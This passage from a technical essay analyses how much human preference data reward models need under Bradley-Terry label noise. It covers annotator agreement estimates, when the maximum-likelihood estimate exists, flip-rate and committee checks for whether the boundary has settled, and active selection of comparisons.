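| 1 | 32.5% | 59% | 196 | 4,900 |
| 2 | 22.2% | 70% | 67 | 1,670 |
| 3 | 16.4% | 77% | 39 | 980 |
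| Noise-free | 0% | 100% | 9 | 44 |

Even at β = 3, where five labels in six match the teacher, reaching 1% error takes 22 times as much data as it would without noise. At β = 1, a student with a perfect boundary would still disagree with 32.5% of new labels, so accuracy on held-out labels is a poor guide to boundary error. Noise of this size is a plausible assumption, since *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that Bradley-Terry sampling altered 33.6% of 300,000 labels in a simulation with a large reward model as the judge.

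### How often people agree

Readers can use the agreement column to estimate β from real datasets. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people without AI tools relabelled pairs that already had human labels. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement among annotators. Ouyang and colleagues report it for the labelers who produced their training data and for a separate group. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper behind Anthropic's dataset, compares crowdworkers with the company's researchers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives agreement rates for labelers and researchers who compared summaries.

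| Source | Who agrees with whom | Agreement | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same person after three days | 68% | 1.8 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | New human labels with the original ones | 76% and 81% | 2.8 and 3.8 |
| *TaP* | Annotators with each other | nearly 80% | 3.6 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators with each other | 73% and 77% | 2.4 and 3 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Crowdworkers with researchers | 63% | 1.4 |
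| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researchers with each other | 73% | 2.4 |

The implied values of β are rough because the calculation treats all disagreement as independent Bradley-Terry noise and some of the samples are tiny. The three-day test had only 75 comparisons, so chance alone could easily move its β to 1.3 or 2.5. Still, nearly all the rates place human labels in the middle regime, where the number of examples needed grows as d/(βε²), so doubling β halves the data needed.

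For Anthropic's 170,000 comparisons, the noise-free curve predicted a boundary error of 1.1% with LLaMA 7B's features. At β = 1.4, the prediction is about 8%. The dataset has only one annotator per prompt (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*), so there are no repeated labels to check that β against.

People also disagreed a lot in early work of this kind. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its authors chose the same one of four responses about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They agreed with their hired labelers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another.

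Some newer datasets look far cleaner, mostly because their developers removed disagreements before measuring agreement. The developers used weighted Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large differences more than small ones. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a κ of 0.89 in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They had collected three to five judgments per pair, kept the three that agreed best and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), similar selection and extra quality checks raised κ for helpfulness ratings from 0.465 to 0.706.

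Selection of this kind raises agreement even if the judgments are random. With only two possible answers, at least three of any five annotators will always give the same one. A high κ after filtering therefore can't be converted into a β.

Taking a majority vote reduces noise. In the summarisation data, replacing one labeler's choice with the most common choice of three raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The Bradley-Terry model with β set to match the 72% predicts a rise to about 76%, close to the measured value.

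But a majority vote uses labels inefficiently. By the Fisher information formula, the majority of three labels carries at most as much information as 2.25 separate labels, and less for pairs that are not close. If new pairs are free to generate, labelling three different pairs once each locates the boundary better than labelling one pair three times.

### Is the disagreement really noise?

The Bradley-Terry formula implies that people should contradict themselves and each other mainly on close pairs, and hardly ever on clear ones. In the summarisation data, agreement between researchers rose as the formula predicts, from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. In the three-day test, people repeated 58.6% of their slight preferences and 73.9% of their strong ones.

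The second figure is lower than we would expect from the formula. Someone who finds one response much better should rarely reverse that preference three days later, yet about a quarter of these judgments changed. The sample had only 46 strong preferences, but the changes look more like the result of inattention or a different mood than of difficulty choosing between similar responses.

The kind of label noise affects how fast the student learns. If annotators mislabeled 10% of pairs regardless of the reward difference, the probability of the first response winning would still jump from 10% to 90% at the boundary. A few labels near the boundary would then be enough to locate it, and an ideal student could keep the 1/α rate. Bradley-Terry noise slows learning more because the probability changes gradually across the boundary. Real labels probably contain both kinds of noise.

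In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate noise without repeated labels by running Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, on several datasets. It flagged 39% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and 48% in SHP, a dataset from online forums, but only 3.6% in HelpSteer. They argue that noise depends on the example, and that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. However, a flag is weak evidence of a mistake, because Cleanlab can also flag a label that correctly records someone's unusual preference.

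*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model could learn. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found much systematic variation. They examined individual judgments from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 before anyone had filtered out disagreements. Annotators had diverging preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, and their agreement was low (κ = 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2).

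They then read samples of these pairs to find the causes of disagreement. A pair could have more than one. Differences over how long or detailed a response should be contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Prompts with more than one sensible reading contributed to about a fifth in each. Errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. A preference for short answers isn't a random mistake, and collecting more labels won't make people who have it agree with people who prefer long ones.

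*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared experts with crowdworkers on MultiPref, where two annotators from each group judged every pair. The two experts chose different labels on 50.1% of pairs, counting a tie as a separate label. Even when the annotators within each group agreed, the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of pairs.

If all four annotators followed one teacher with β between 2 and 2.5, noise alone would produce about as many reversals as that last figure, ignoring ties. The figure therefore doesn't prove that the groups want different things. Better evidence against pure noise is that the groups' majority labels differed about equally often whether the two language models being compared were close in quality or far apart. This evidence is still indirect, because a weaker model can give the better response to a particular prompt.

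Differences in taste slow a single reward model's learning just as noise does, because the labels pull its weights in different directions. They also mean there may be no single right boundary to find. The β values in the table describe how much people disagree, but they don't separate error from differences in taste.

### When the estimate does not exist

Logistic regression can also have no maximum-likelihood estimate. This estimate is the set of weights that makes the observed labels most probable, which is the same as minimising the Bradley-Terry loss without a penalty. If some weight vector ranks every training pair correctly, scaling it up always lowers the loss, so no finite weights are best. Statisticians call such data separable. The estimate exists only if the data overlap, meaning that every weight vector ranks at least one training pair wrongly.

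Coin-flip labels stop being separable at two examples per dimension. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate*, proved that the threshold remains sharp when the labels depend on the features. With the boundary through the origin, as in a reward model, it lies at n/d = 1/h, where

h = minimum over s of E[(sV − Z)₊²].

Here Z is a standard normal number, V is the reward difference t·z multiplied by the label ±1, and the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. A positive V is a label that agrees with the teacher. Evaluating the formula gives these thresholds:

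| β | Examples per dimension at the threshold | Comparisons for 4,096 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8,200 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 9,300 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 15,000 |
| Noise-free | unlimited | unlimited |

HelpSteer2-Preference has 9,125 comparisons, which is about 2.2 per feature for a reward head with 4,096 features. At β = 1 this ratio would be just below the threshold, so the head could fit every label even though about a third of them contradict the teacher.

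Candès and Sur checked the theory by simulating datasets of 4,000 examples and testing each for separability. The data changed from separable to overlapping where the formula predicted. The result also holds when Gaussian features are correlated, which makes it more relevant to reward models than the curves that require equal spread in every direction. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to other formulas for binary labels and to elliptical distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian.

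Cleaner labels raise the threshold. In the noise-free limit, the teacher's own weights rank every pair correctly, so the data are always separable and the estimate never exists, yet the boundary error falls fastest in this limit. Below the threshold, the scale of the weights grows without limit as training continues, which pushes every predicted probability towards 0 or 1, but the direction of the weights can still be good. A penalty on large weights keeps the scale finite, and stopping after one pass through the data has a similar effect.

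Passing the threshold doesn't make the estimate accurate either. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) discusses corrections that statisticians apply to the estimate when the number of features is a sizeable fraction of the number of examples. These corrections work only where the estimate exists.

### Does it help to train on clear-cut pairs?

If close pairs have unreliable labels, it seems natural to prefer data with few of them. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise with a margin condition. The probability of drawing a prompt whose best response wins with probability below 1/2 + u must be at most a constant times u^(a/(1−a)), where a is between 0 and 1. The condition places almost no limit on close pairs when a is near 0 and nearly rules them out when a is near 1.

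Regret here is the average reward lost by choosing the response that the learned model ranks highest. If the learned rewards have a mean squared error of E, regret is at most proportional to E^(1/3) without the condition and E^(1/(3−2a)) with it. For E = 0.001, and ignoring constants, the bound is 0.1 without the condition, 0.03 at a = 1/2, and close to 0.001 as a approaches 1. The condition lowers the bound because errors in the rewards change the choice only when they exceed the gap between the responses' rewards, and clear preferences mean large gaps.

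For deep networks, the bound on regret falls with the number of comparisons N as N^(−s/((d+2s)(3−2a))), up to logarithmic factors, where s measures the smoothness of the true reward and d is the input dimension. With d = 10 and s = 2, halving this bound takes about 2 million times as much data without the margin condition (a = 0) and about 128 times as much when a is near 1. These figures are for the hardest reward functions of a given smoothness, and real ones may be far easier to learn.

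The Gaussian teacher already satisfies the condition with a = 1/2, because the share of pairs with a win probability within u of 1/2 is proportional to u. But Hsu and Mazumdar observe that the condition improves bounds on classification error, not bounds on the weights. Clear preferences reduce the effect of mistakes near the boundary, but they don't help locate it.

Luo and colleagues also ran a simulation with ten input dimensions and 16,384 training comparisons. They replaced the win probabilities of 10% to 80% of the pairs with random values between 40% and 60%, and tested on clean data. As the share of ambiguous pairs grew, regret rose and varied more from run to run. This confirms that making clear labels ambiguous does harm, but it doesn't show whether a developer should discard pairs that are already ambiguous.

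In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested that choice on Anthropic's dataset. They trained a first reward model, sorted the pairs by the size of the reward difference it predicted, and trained new reward models on the clearest pairs. They then used each reward model to train a policy and asked GPT-4 whether the policy's responses beat the dataset's preferred responses.

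| Starting model | Win rate, all pairs | Win rate, clearest pairs | Share of pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 75.0% | 50% |

These are the best results for each model over several filter settings, so they make the method look somewhat better than it is. Keeping too few pairs generally made results worse, and Lin and colleagues attribute this to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference.

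The perceptron theory instead predicts that discarding close pairs slows learning. Their labels are the least predictable, but under the Bradley-Terry formula they carry the most information about the boundary's direction. At β = 1.4, the closest 40% of pairs supply about half of the Fisher information, so discarding them should roughly double the number of comparisons needed for a given boundary error.

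Part of the explanation may be that filtering hardly moved the boundary. The filtered reward models were about as accurate on test labels as the others, but they predicted larger reward differences. Larger differences weigh more against the penalty that keeps a policy near its starting point, and that alone could change the policy.

Using GPT-4 as the judge may also explain part of the improvement from filtering. When GPT-4 relabelled a sample of the training pairs, it matched the original labels less than half the time on the least clear fifth and 83% of the time on the clearest fifth. Filtering therefore tended to keep labels that GPT-4 agreed with, and GPT-4 then scored the policies. Having new human judges score the policies would show how much of the improvement remains.

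## How can one tell that the boundary has stopped moving?

A developer who has trained a reward model on 50,000 comparisons may want to know whether another 50,000 would change its rankings. The usual check is to plot accuracy on held-out comparisons against the amount of training data and see whether the curve has flattened. This check is unreliable with human labels, because accuracy flattens long before the boundary stops moving. It would work if the labels had no noise, since accuracy would then equal 100% minus the boundary error.

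### Why accuracy flattens early

Label error can't fall below the share of labels that contradict the teacher. At β = 1 that share is 32.5%, so accuracy can't exceed about 67.5%.

An imperfect student falls below the ceiling only because of pairs it ranks differently from the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives such a pair a reward difference of x. The label matches the teacher's ranking with probability σ(β|x|) and the student's with probability σ(−β|x|). The student's expected accuracy on the pair is lower than the teacher's by the difference between these probabilities, which is about β|x|/2 when x is small.

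If the angle θ between student and teacher is small, they disagree only on pairs where |x| is at most about θ. The share of such pairs is proportional to θ, and so is the average loss on each of them. Averaging over Gaussian feature differences gives

label error − floor ≈ βθ²/(4√(2π)) ≈ 0.1βθ².

A boundary error of 5% corresponds to θ ≈ 0.157, so at β = 1 it lowers accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. The table combines this formula with the 0.70/√α rate for noisy labels.

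| Boundary error | Examples per dimension (β = 1) | Accuracy below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 3.7 points |
| 10% | 49 | 1.0 points |
| 5% | 196 | 0.25 points |
| 2% | 1,200 | 0.04 points |
| 1% | 4,900 | 0.01 points |

Going from 49 to 196 examples per dimension halves the boundary error but raises accuracy by only about 0.7 points.

Test sets are rarely large enough to show such differences. With 10,000 test pairs, the standard error of the accuracy is 0.47 points, nearly twice the gap that a 5% boundary error leaves. It would take about 145,000 pairs to make that gap twice the standard error. Scoring two models on the same pairs helps, because the pairs on which they agree cancel out. But if a developer doubles the training data when the boundary error is 5%, accuracy rises by only 0.12 points, and the standard error of that change is still 0.19 points.

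Real test sets can be much smaller. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan trained a group of twenty reward models and stopped when the group's accuracy on held-out data had not improved for eight consecutive evaluations. The held-out set had 485 pairs, and the models' average accuracy was 58.6%, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points for a single model.

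Developers don't know the accuracy ceiling, either. Hsu and Mazumdar prove that the minimum label error is at most about 0.8/β, but this bound can be loose. At β = 3 the bound is 27%, while the actual minimum is 16.4%. Estimates of β from annotator agreement aren't precise enough to locate the ceiling, because taking β to be 1 when it is 0.98 puts the ceiling 0.27 points too high, which is more than the whole effect of a 5% boundary error.

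Taking the majority of three labels for each test pair helps slightly. Near the boundary, a majority label is 1.5 times as sensitive to the reward difference as a single label, so the gap grows from 0.25 to about 0.37 points.

Accuracy is still useful early on, since a model that gains whole percentage points with each doubling of the data clearly hasn't settled. If the reward model will only rank pairs like the ones it was trained on, it is reasonable to argue that later errors don't matter, because they fall on pairs that people find nearly equal.

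### How many rankings change when the data double

A more sensitive check needs no test labels. The developer trains one reward model on half of a dataset and another on all of it, then counts how many pairs outside the dataset the two models rank differently.

The theory relates this flip rate to the boundary error. The posterior is the probability distribution over possible teachers given the labels. It is uniform over the version space when the labels are noise-free and the prior is uniform over directions. Let m₁ and m₂ be the posterior-mean students, which are the average weight vectors under the posterior after the first dataset and after the larger one.

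Before the extra labels arrive, the best guess for m₂ is m₁. (If one could predict which way the average would move, it should have moved there already.) The scalar product m₁·m₂ is therefore on average the same as m₁·m₁, which is q₁. Since the two vectors have lengths √q₁ and √q₂, the angle φ between them satisfies

cos φ = q₁/√(q₁q₂) = √(q₁/q₂).

Each student's angle to the teacher satisfies cos θ = √q. For small angles, this gives

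φ² ≈ θ₁² − θ₂².

So the old error, the movement and the remaining error form a right triangle, with the old error as the longest side. Without noise, doubling the data halves θ, so the boundary moves by √(1 − 1/4) ≈ 0.87 times the old error. With noise, doubling the data divides θ by √2, so the boundary moves by √(1 − 1/2) ≈ 0.71 times the old error.

Large-sample logistic regression gives the same 0.71. The error of a student trained on all the data is roughly the average of the independent errors of two students, each trained on half. The difference between the full student and either half student therefore has half the variance of the half student's error, so its standard deviation is about 0.71 times as large.

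For β = 1, successive doublings look like this:

| Examples per dimension | Rankings that change | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 49 to 98 | 7.1% | 0.48 points |
| 98 to 196 | 5.0% | 0.24 points |
| 196 to 392 | 3.5% | 0.12 points |
| 392 to 784 | 2.5% | 0.06 points |

The boundary never stops moving, but it slows down. Each doubling of the labels moves it 71% as far as the previous doubling and requires twice as many new labels. In the last row of the table, accuracy has almost stopped improving, but one ranking in 40 still changes.

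Developers can run this check on data they already have by training one model on a random half and another on all of it. With noisy labels, the flip rate equals the boundary error of the full model, because φ and θ₂ are both θ₁/√2. If 6% of rankings change between the two models, about 6% of the full model's rankings are still wrong. Without noise, the remaining error would be 58% of the flip rate, or about 3.5%.

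The flip rate after a small addition of data understates the boundary error. With noise, 10% more comparisons should change about 0.3 times as many rankings as are currently wrong, so a flip rate of 1.5% after such an addition implies a boundary error of 5%.

Flip rates are easy to measure because each test pair needs only two responses from a language model and no human judgment. With 10,000 pairs, a flip rate of 5% has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. The formulas assume fixed features, a well-chosen penalty on large weights and complete training. If developers retrain the whole network each time, some flips come from randomness in training, so the boundary looks less settled than it is.

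### Two students from the same data

One can also estimate the boundary error without changing the amount of data. Draw two students at random from the posterior and count the pairs they rank differently. If the assumed prior and noise are right, the teacher is just another random draw from the same posterior. Two random students therefore disagree with each other as often as a random student disagrees with the teacher. (The posterior-mean student does better, with an error about √2 times smaller when the errors are small.)

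Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, turned this into a stopping rule for noise-free labels. Two random members of the version space rank each new pair. If they agree, the learner discards the pair. If they disagree, it asks for the label and updates the version space. After n labels, it stops once the students have agreed on more than

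(1/ε) ln(π²(n + 1)²/(3δ))

pairs in a row. Here ε is the largest acceptable error, and δ controls the chance of stopping too early.

With ε and δ both at 5%, the rule requires a run of about 360 agreements after 1,000 labels. If the error were above 5%, the probability of such a run would be less than 0.95³⁶⁰, or about one in 100 million. The run must be this long because the learner gets another chance to stop by luck after every label. Over the whole process, the chance of stopping with an error above 5% is at most δ/2, or 2.5%.

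The rule still works if the assumed prior is somewhat wrong. If no event is more than λ times as probable under the true prior as under the assumed one, the bound on the error grows by a factor of λ². That is tolerable for λ = 2, but λ can be enormous when there are many weights. Errors of 1% in the assumed density for each of 4,096 independent weights can multiply to a λ of about 5 × 10¹⁷.

Sampling from the posterior of a reward head is fairly easy. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) cites the standard result that, with enough data, the posterior is approximately Gaussian, centred on the fitted weight vector, with the inverse of the Fisher information matrix as its covariance. A developer can therefore fit the head once and generate as many students as needed by adding Gaussian noise with that covariance to the fitted weights.

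The table shows what each check should give for a posterior-mean student with a boundary error of 5%.

| Check | Noise-free labels | Noisy labels, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy below its ceiling | 5 points | 0.25 points |
| Flips when the data double | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| Flips between half the data and all of it | 8.7% | 5% |
| Disagreement between students trained on separate halves | 14% | 10% |
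| Disagreement between two posterior draws | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Disagreement between two fully trained heads, same data, new random seeds | 0% | 0% |

### When agreement means nothing

The last row covers a common type of ensemble, in which several reward models are trained on the same data from different random starting points. With fixed features, the Bradley-Terry loss is a convex function of the head's weights, and adding a squared penalty gives it exactly one minimum. Every fully trained head reaches that minimum, so the heads agree perfectly whether they were trained on 5,000 comparisons or 5 million. Any disagreement between them shows only that training was incomplete.

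This makes it harder to interpret an experiment by Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. They trained a reward model based on Google's small language model Gemma-2B on a mixture of about 50,000 comparisons. They then added nine more heads, froze the rest of the network and trained all ten heads for half a pass through the same data. Each head has 2,048 weights, so there were about 24 comparisons per dimension.

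In their paper on risk-aware alignment, Banerjee and colleagues report how much such an ensemble's scores, which run from 1 to 20, vary on four groups of test pairs.

| Test pairs | Median variance of the preferred response's score | Median variance of the difference between the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

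Most of the variation in single scores disappears when one subtracts the score of the other response. We should expect this because comparisons within a prompt can't determine the weights of features that depend only on the prompt. Training leaves those weights at their initial values, so each head can add its own offset to both scores without changing any ranking.

Some of the remaining variation among the heads is probably left over from their different starting weights, because they trained for only half an epoch. The heads share frozen features, so full training with a penalty would have made them identical. In the 2025 paper, Banerjee and colleagues instead interpret the variation as meaningful variance in learned preferences.

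The variation may still carry some information, because training moves weights slowly in directions that the comparisons barely constrain, so the heads should stay furthest apart there. But the amount of variation depends on the learning rate and on when training stops, and one can't convert it into a boundary error. The variance also doesn't show how many rankings differ. A standard deviation of 1.2 points changes many rankings if the typical score difference is 0.5, and few if it is 5.

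Even correct posterior draws can mislead if all the students share a bias. Suppose annotators habitually choose the longer response. More labels then move every student towards the same preference for length, so disagreement falls towards zero while the error against what people would want on reflection stays the same. The same happens if the features leave out something that matters. In both cases the posterior doesn't cover the true rule, so disagreement underestimates the error. Students that agree on familiar pairs may also still disagree on the new kinds of responses that a policy produces after training.

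### Asking about the pairs that students dispute

Disagreement among plausible students also helps identify which comparisons are worth labelling. If they all rank a pair the same way, a noise-free label for that pair rules out none of them.

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) illustrates this with a guessing game. A teacher picks a number between 0 and 1, and a student asks whether it is above or below some value. If the student asks about random values, 20 answers narrow the number down to an interval about a tenth wide on average. If the student always asks about the middle of the remaining interval, 20 answers narrow it down to about a millionth.

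For a perceptron, the equivalent of the middle is a pair that divides the version space into two equal volumes. Calculating those volumes is impractical, so Seung and colleagues use a committee of students drawn at random from the version space. They show the committee random inputs until one splits its votes evenly, then ask the teacher to label only that input.

Each label supplies less information as the student improves if the examples are random, but the information per label approaches a constant if a committee chooses them. Their formula gives about 0.75 bits for a committee of two, and larger committees approach the maximum of 1 bit. The volume of the version space scales roughly as the error to the power d, the number of dimensions, so every d labels reduce the logarithm of the error by a constant amount and the error falls exponentially. With a committee of two, it halves with every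 1.3 labels per dimension.

Reducing a random student's error from 5% to 1% then takes about 3 more labels per dimension, compared with 50 for random pairs. For a reward head with 4,096 features, that is about 13,000 comparisons instead of 205,000.

The committee helps very little at the start. When α is small, almost any pair divides the version space fairly evenly, and the learning curve stays close to the one for random examples. Later, disputed pairs take longer to find: if the students disagree on 1% of pairs, the learner has to go through about 100 to find one. This is acceptable for reward models, since generating responses costs much less than labelling them.

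Another option is to construct the best query instead of searching for it. Freund and colleagues report that when Baum and Lang tried this with handwritten characters, many of the constructed images didn't contain a recognisable character, so people couldn't label them. A reward model would have the same problem, because an ideal feature difference may not correspond to any two readable responses.

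Freund and colleagues also show why information gain alone is a poor guide. Suppose there are two kinds of question, each with its own unknown threshold. A learner that queries only the first kind can gain a full bit every time and still learn nothing about the second. Drawing candidates from the natural stream of examples avoids this, because questions of the second kind keep appearing and the committee keeps disagreeing about them.

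"Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm" proves that the error falls exponentially with the number of queries if the information per query stays above a constant, and that this holds for perceptrons when the inputs and the prior are close to uniform. But the guarantee is weak in high dimensions. It requires an initial phase of random examples that confines the version space to a cone, and the guaranteed information per query contains the factor c⁵ᵈ, where c is the cosine of the cone's angle. For d = 4,096, this factor exceeds one half only when the boundary error is already below about 0.3%. The replica calculation predicts a benefit much earlier, and simulations of small perceptrons by Seung and colleagues agree.

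### Should one keep hard examples or easy ones?

Selection can also take place after labelling, which saves computation but not annotators' time. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) use the replica method to study this kind of selection for noise-free perceptrons. They briefly train a first student, the probe, on all the data. They then sort the examples by margin, which is the probe's score in favour of the correct label, from hard (small margin) to easy (large margin), and train a new student on a subset.

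With few examples per dimension, keeping the easy ones works better because they show the rough direction of the boundary. Once there are enough examples that the student has learned this direction, keeping the hard ones works better because they determine its details. Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch when they trained an image classifier on subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures.

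Keeping a fixed share of the hardest examples doesn't change the 1/α rate in the long run. Exponential improvement requires keeping a shrinking share as the dataset grows, and that requires an accurate probe. If the probe is 10° from the teacher (a boundary error of 5.6%), keeping less than 24% of a large dataset brings no further benefit. At 20° (11% error), the limit is 46%. These limits arise because an inaccurate probe selects pairs near its own boundary, many of which are far from the teacher's.

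Results were more modest on ImageNet, a much larger collection of natural images. Most of the selection methods tested did poorly, and the best could discard about 20% of the images without losing accuracy.

Applying this recipe directly to human preferences would be a mistake, because a pair whose label contradicts a good probe has a negative margin and so counts as one of the hardest examples. With a perfect probe at β = 1, almost all of the hardest third would be such pairs, and a student trained on them would learn to rank responses backwards. Sorting pairs by the size of the reward difference, regardless of label, avoids this.

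Lin and colleagues had success keeping only the clearest pairs, which looks like the case where data are scarce and easy examples are more useful than hard ones. But label noise could also explain this result, since clear pairs have more reliable labels.

### How much of the gain survives noise?

Bradley-Terry noise removes the exponential gain. The committee members' predictions differ mainly on pairs close to the boundary, and as the members improve, the labels of those pairs become nearly random. The exponential phase can last only while the angle θ is larger than about 1/β. With human labels, β is mostly between 1 and 4, so the phase ends almost immediately.

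The remaining saving from choosing near ties is a constant factor. A pair exactly on the boundary carries Fisher information of β²/4 about the boundary's direction, while a random pair carries J. The largest possible saving is the ratio of the two, β²/(4J), if the chosen pairs have the same spread of feature differences in all other directions as random pairs.

| β | α for 5% error, random pairs | α for 5% error, only near ties | Labels saved |
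|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 162 | 17% |
| 2 | 67 | 41 | 40% |
| 3 | 39 | 18 | 54% |

These savings are optimistic because a learner doesn't know at first where the boundary is. The rate also stays at 1/√α.

Choosing which response pairs to label can help more with real features than in the Gaussian model. The information from a pair grows with the square of the length of its feature difference, so a near tie between two very different responses can be as informative as many near ties between similar ones. In the Gaussian model with many dimensions, all feature differences have almost the same length, so choosing the longest ones helps little.

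### Tests on reward models

Shen and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing which response pairs to label. The responses came from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts from Anthropic's dataset, and existing "gold" reward models labeled the pairs in place of human annotators. In each round, the researchers used a rule to select between 125 and 1,000 pairs from a pool of about 20,000, then retrained a small reward network on all the labels so far. They tested how well the network ranked 500 responses to each new prompt and how good its top-ranked response was.

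Two versions of a rule called D-optimal design did best and gave the most stable results. This rule selects the batch that maximises the determinant of the Fisher information matrix

∑ zzᵀ p(1 − p),

where z is a pair's feature difference and p is the predicted chance that the first response wins. The rule prefers pairs that are uncertain, have large feature differences and point in different directions from each other. Shen and colleagues compare an uninformative pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

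Choosing the pairs with p closest to 50% was less effective, although the Gaussian calculation favours such near ties. One likely reason is that two nearly identical responses also have p close to 50%, but their z is close to zero, so their label carries almost no information. It fits this explanation that the closest-to-50% rule improved the most when the researchers allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts, which are rarely near copies of each other. Every other rule improved too.

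Smaller batches also helped the D-optimal rules, because the model was updated more often. Retraining on 10,000 labels took a few minutes, far less time than people would need to provide them.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, criticize D-optimal design for reducing uncertainty about the weights in general, when ranking depends only on whether each reward difference is positive or negative. A confidence interval from 1 to 5 settles the ranking of a pair, even though it is much wider than an interval from −0.1 to 0.2, which leaves the ranking open. Their methods therefore concentrate on pairs whose intervals include zero. They report consistent improvements over existing methods on synthetic data and real preference datasets, both in reward-model accuracy and when the reward model picks the best of several responses.

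The same intervals give a strict test of whether the boundary has settled. At β = 1, a student with 5% boundary error ranks only 5% of random pairs wrongly, but an ordinary 95% interval includes zero for about 24% of random pairs. The data can't yet rule out a change in ranking for those 24%.

Zhao and Jun also show that the number of labels needed to settle every pair grows as the inverse square of the smallest reward difference, so a pair half as far from a tie needs about four times as many. They have to assume that no pair in the pool is an exact tie, because no number of labels would settle one.

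Active selection seems most attractive when labels are scarce. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that its method, Swiss InfoGain, produces more diverse and higher-quality annotations when the budget is tight. Liu and colleagues caution that many selection methods rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that researchers haven't fully studied how good those approximations are for deep networks. They suggest choosing informative annotators as well as informative pairs.

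A developer who selects pairs actively should still set aside a random sample for measuring flips and disagreement. The selected pairs are unusually close to the boundary, so flip rates on them would greatly overstate how much the boundary is still moving.

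## What takes the place of the input dimension in a real reward model?

The learning curves give the number of comparisons per dimension, so predicting a total also requires the number of dimensions, d. Several quantities in a reward model could serve as d, and they lead to very different totals. For a boundary error of 5%, the table uses 8.8 comparisons per dimension without noise and 196 with noise at β = 1.

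| d | What it could stand for | Comparisons, no noise | Comparisons, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A guess at the number of dimensions of human values | 88 | 2,000 |
| 100 | The number of reward directions beyond which adding more stopped helping in one experiment | 880 | 20,000 |
| 2,048 | Features of a reward model built on Gemma-2B | 18,000 | 400,000 |
| 4,096 | Features of a reward model built on Llama 3 8B | 36,000 | 800,000 |

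The total grows 410-fold from the first row to the last, while noise multiplies it by only 22. (The formulas are for large d. At d = 10 they overstate the noisy total by about a tenth, because only nine directions are at right angles to the teacher.)

### Counting weights

The width of the last hidden layer is the natural choice if developers train only the head. But they commonly train all the layers, so one could also count every trained weight. A model with 8 billion weights would then need 70 billion noise-free comparisons to reach a 5% error. Anthropic's 170,000 comparisons would leave the model's error at 49.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

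Real reward models do far better than that. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* that a reward model of this size reaches about 86% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test set of comparisons. (This is a different Luo from the one who studied the margin condition.) The number of trained parameters therefore can't serve as d. The width may also be too large, because the features of a trained network overlap in what they measure.

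### Counting directions by their variance

Feature differences vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these directions and orders them by variance. The first is the direction in which the differences vary most, the second is the one at right angles to the first in which they vary most, and so on. The list of variances λ₁, λ₂, … is called the spectrum.

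*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses a standard way to turn a spectrum into an effective dimension:

d_eff(λ) = ∑ᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ).

A direction counts as nearly 1 if its variance is far above the threshold λ, as ½ if the two are equal, and as nearly 0 if its variance is far below λ. The threshold depends on the penalty on large weights. With more data, the best penalty per example shrinks, so more directions count.

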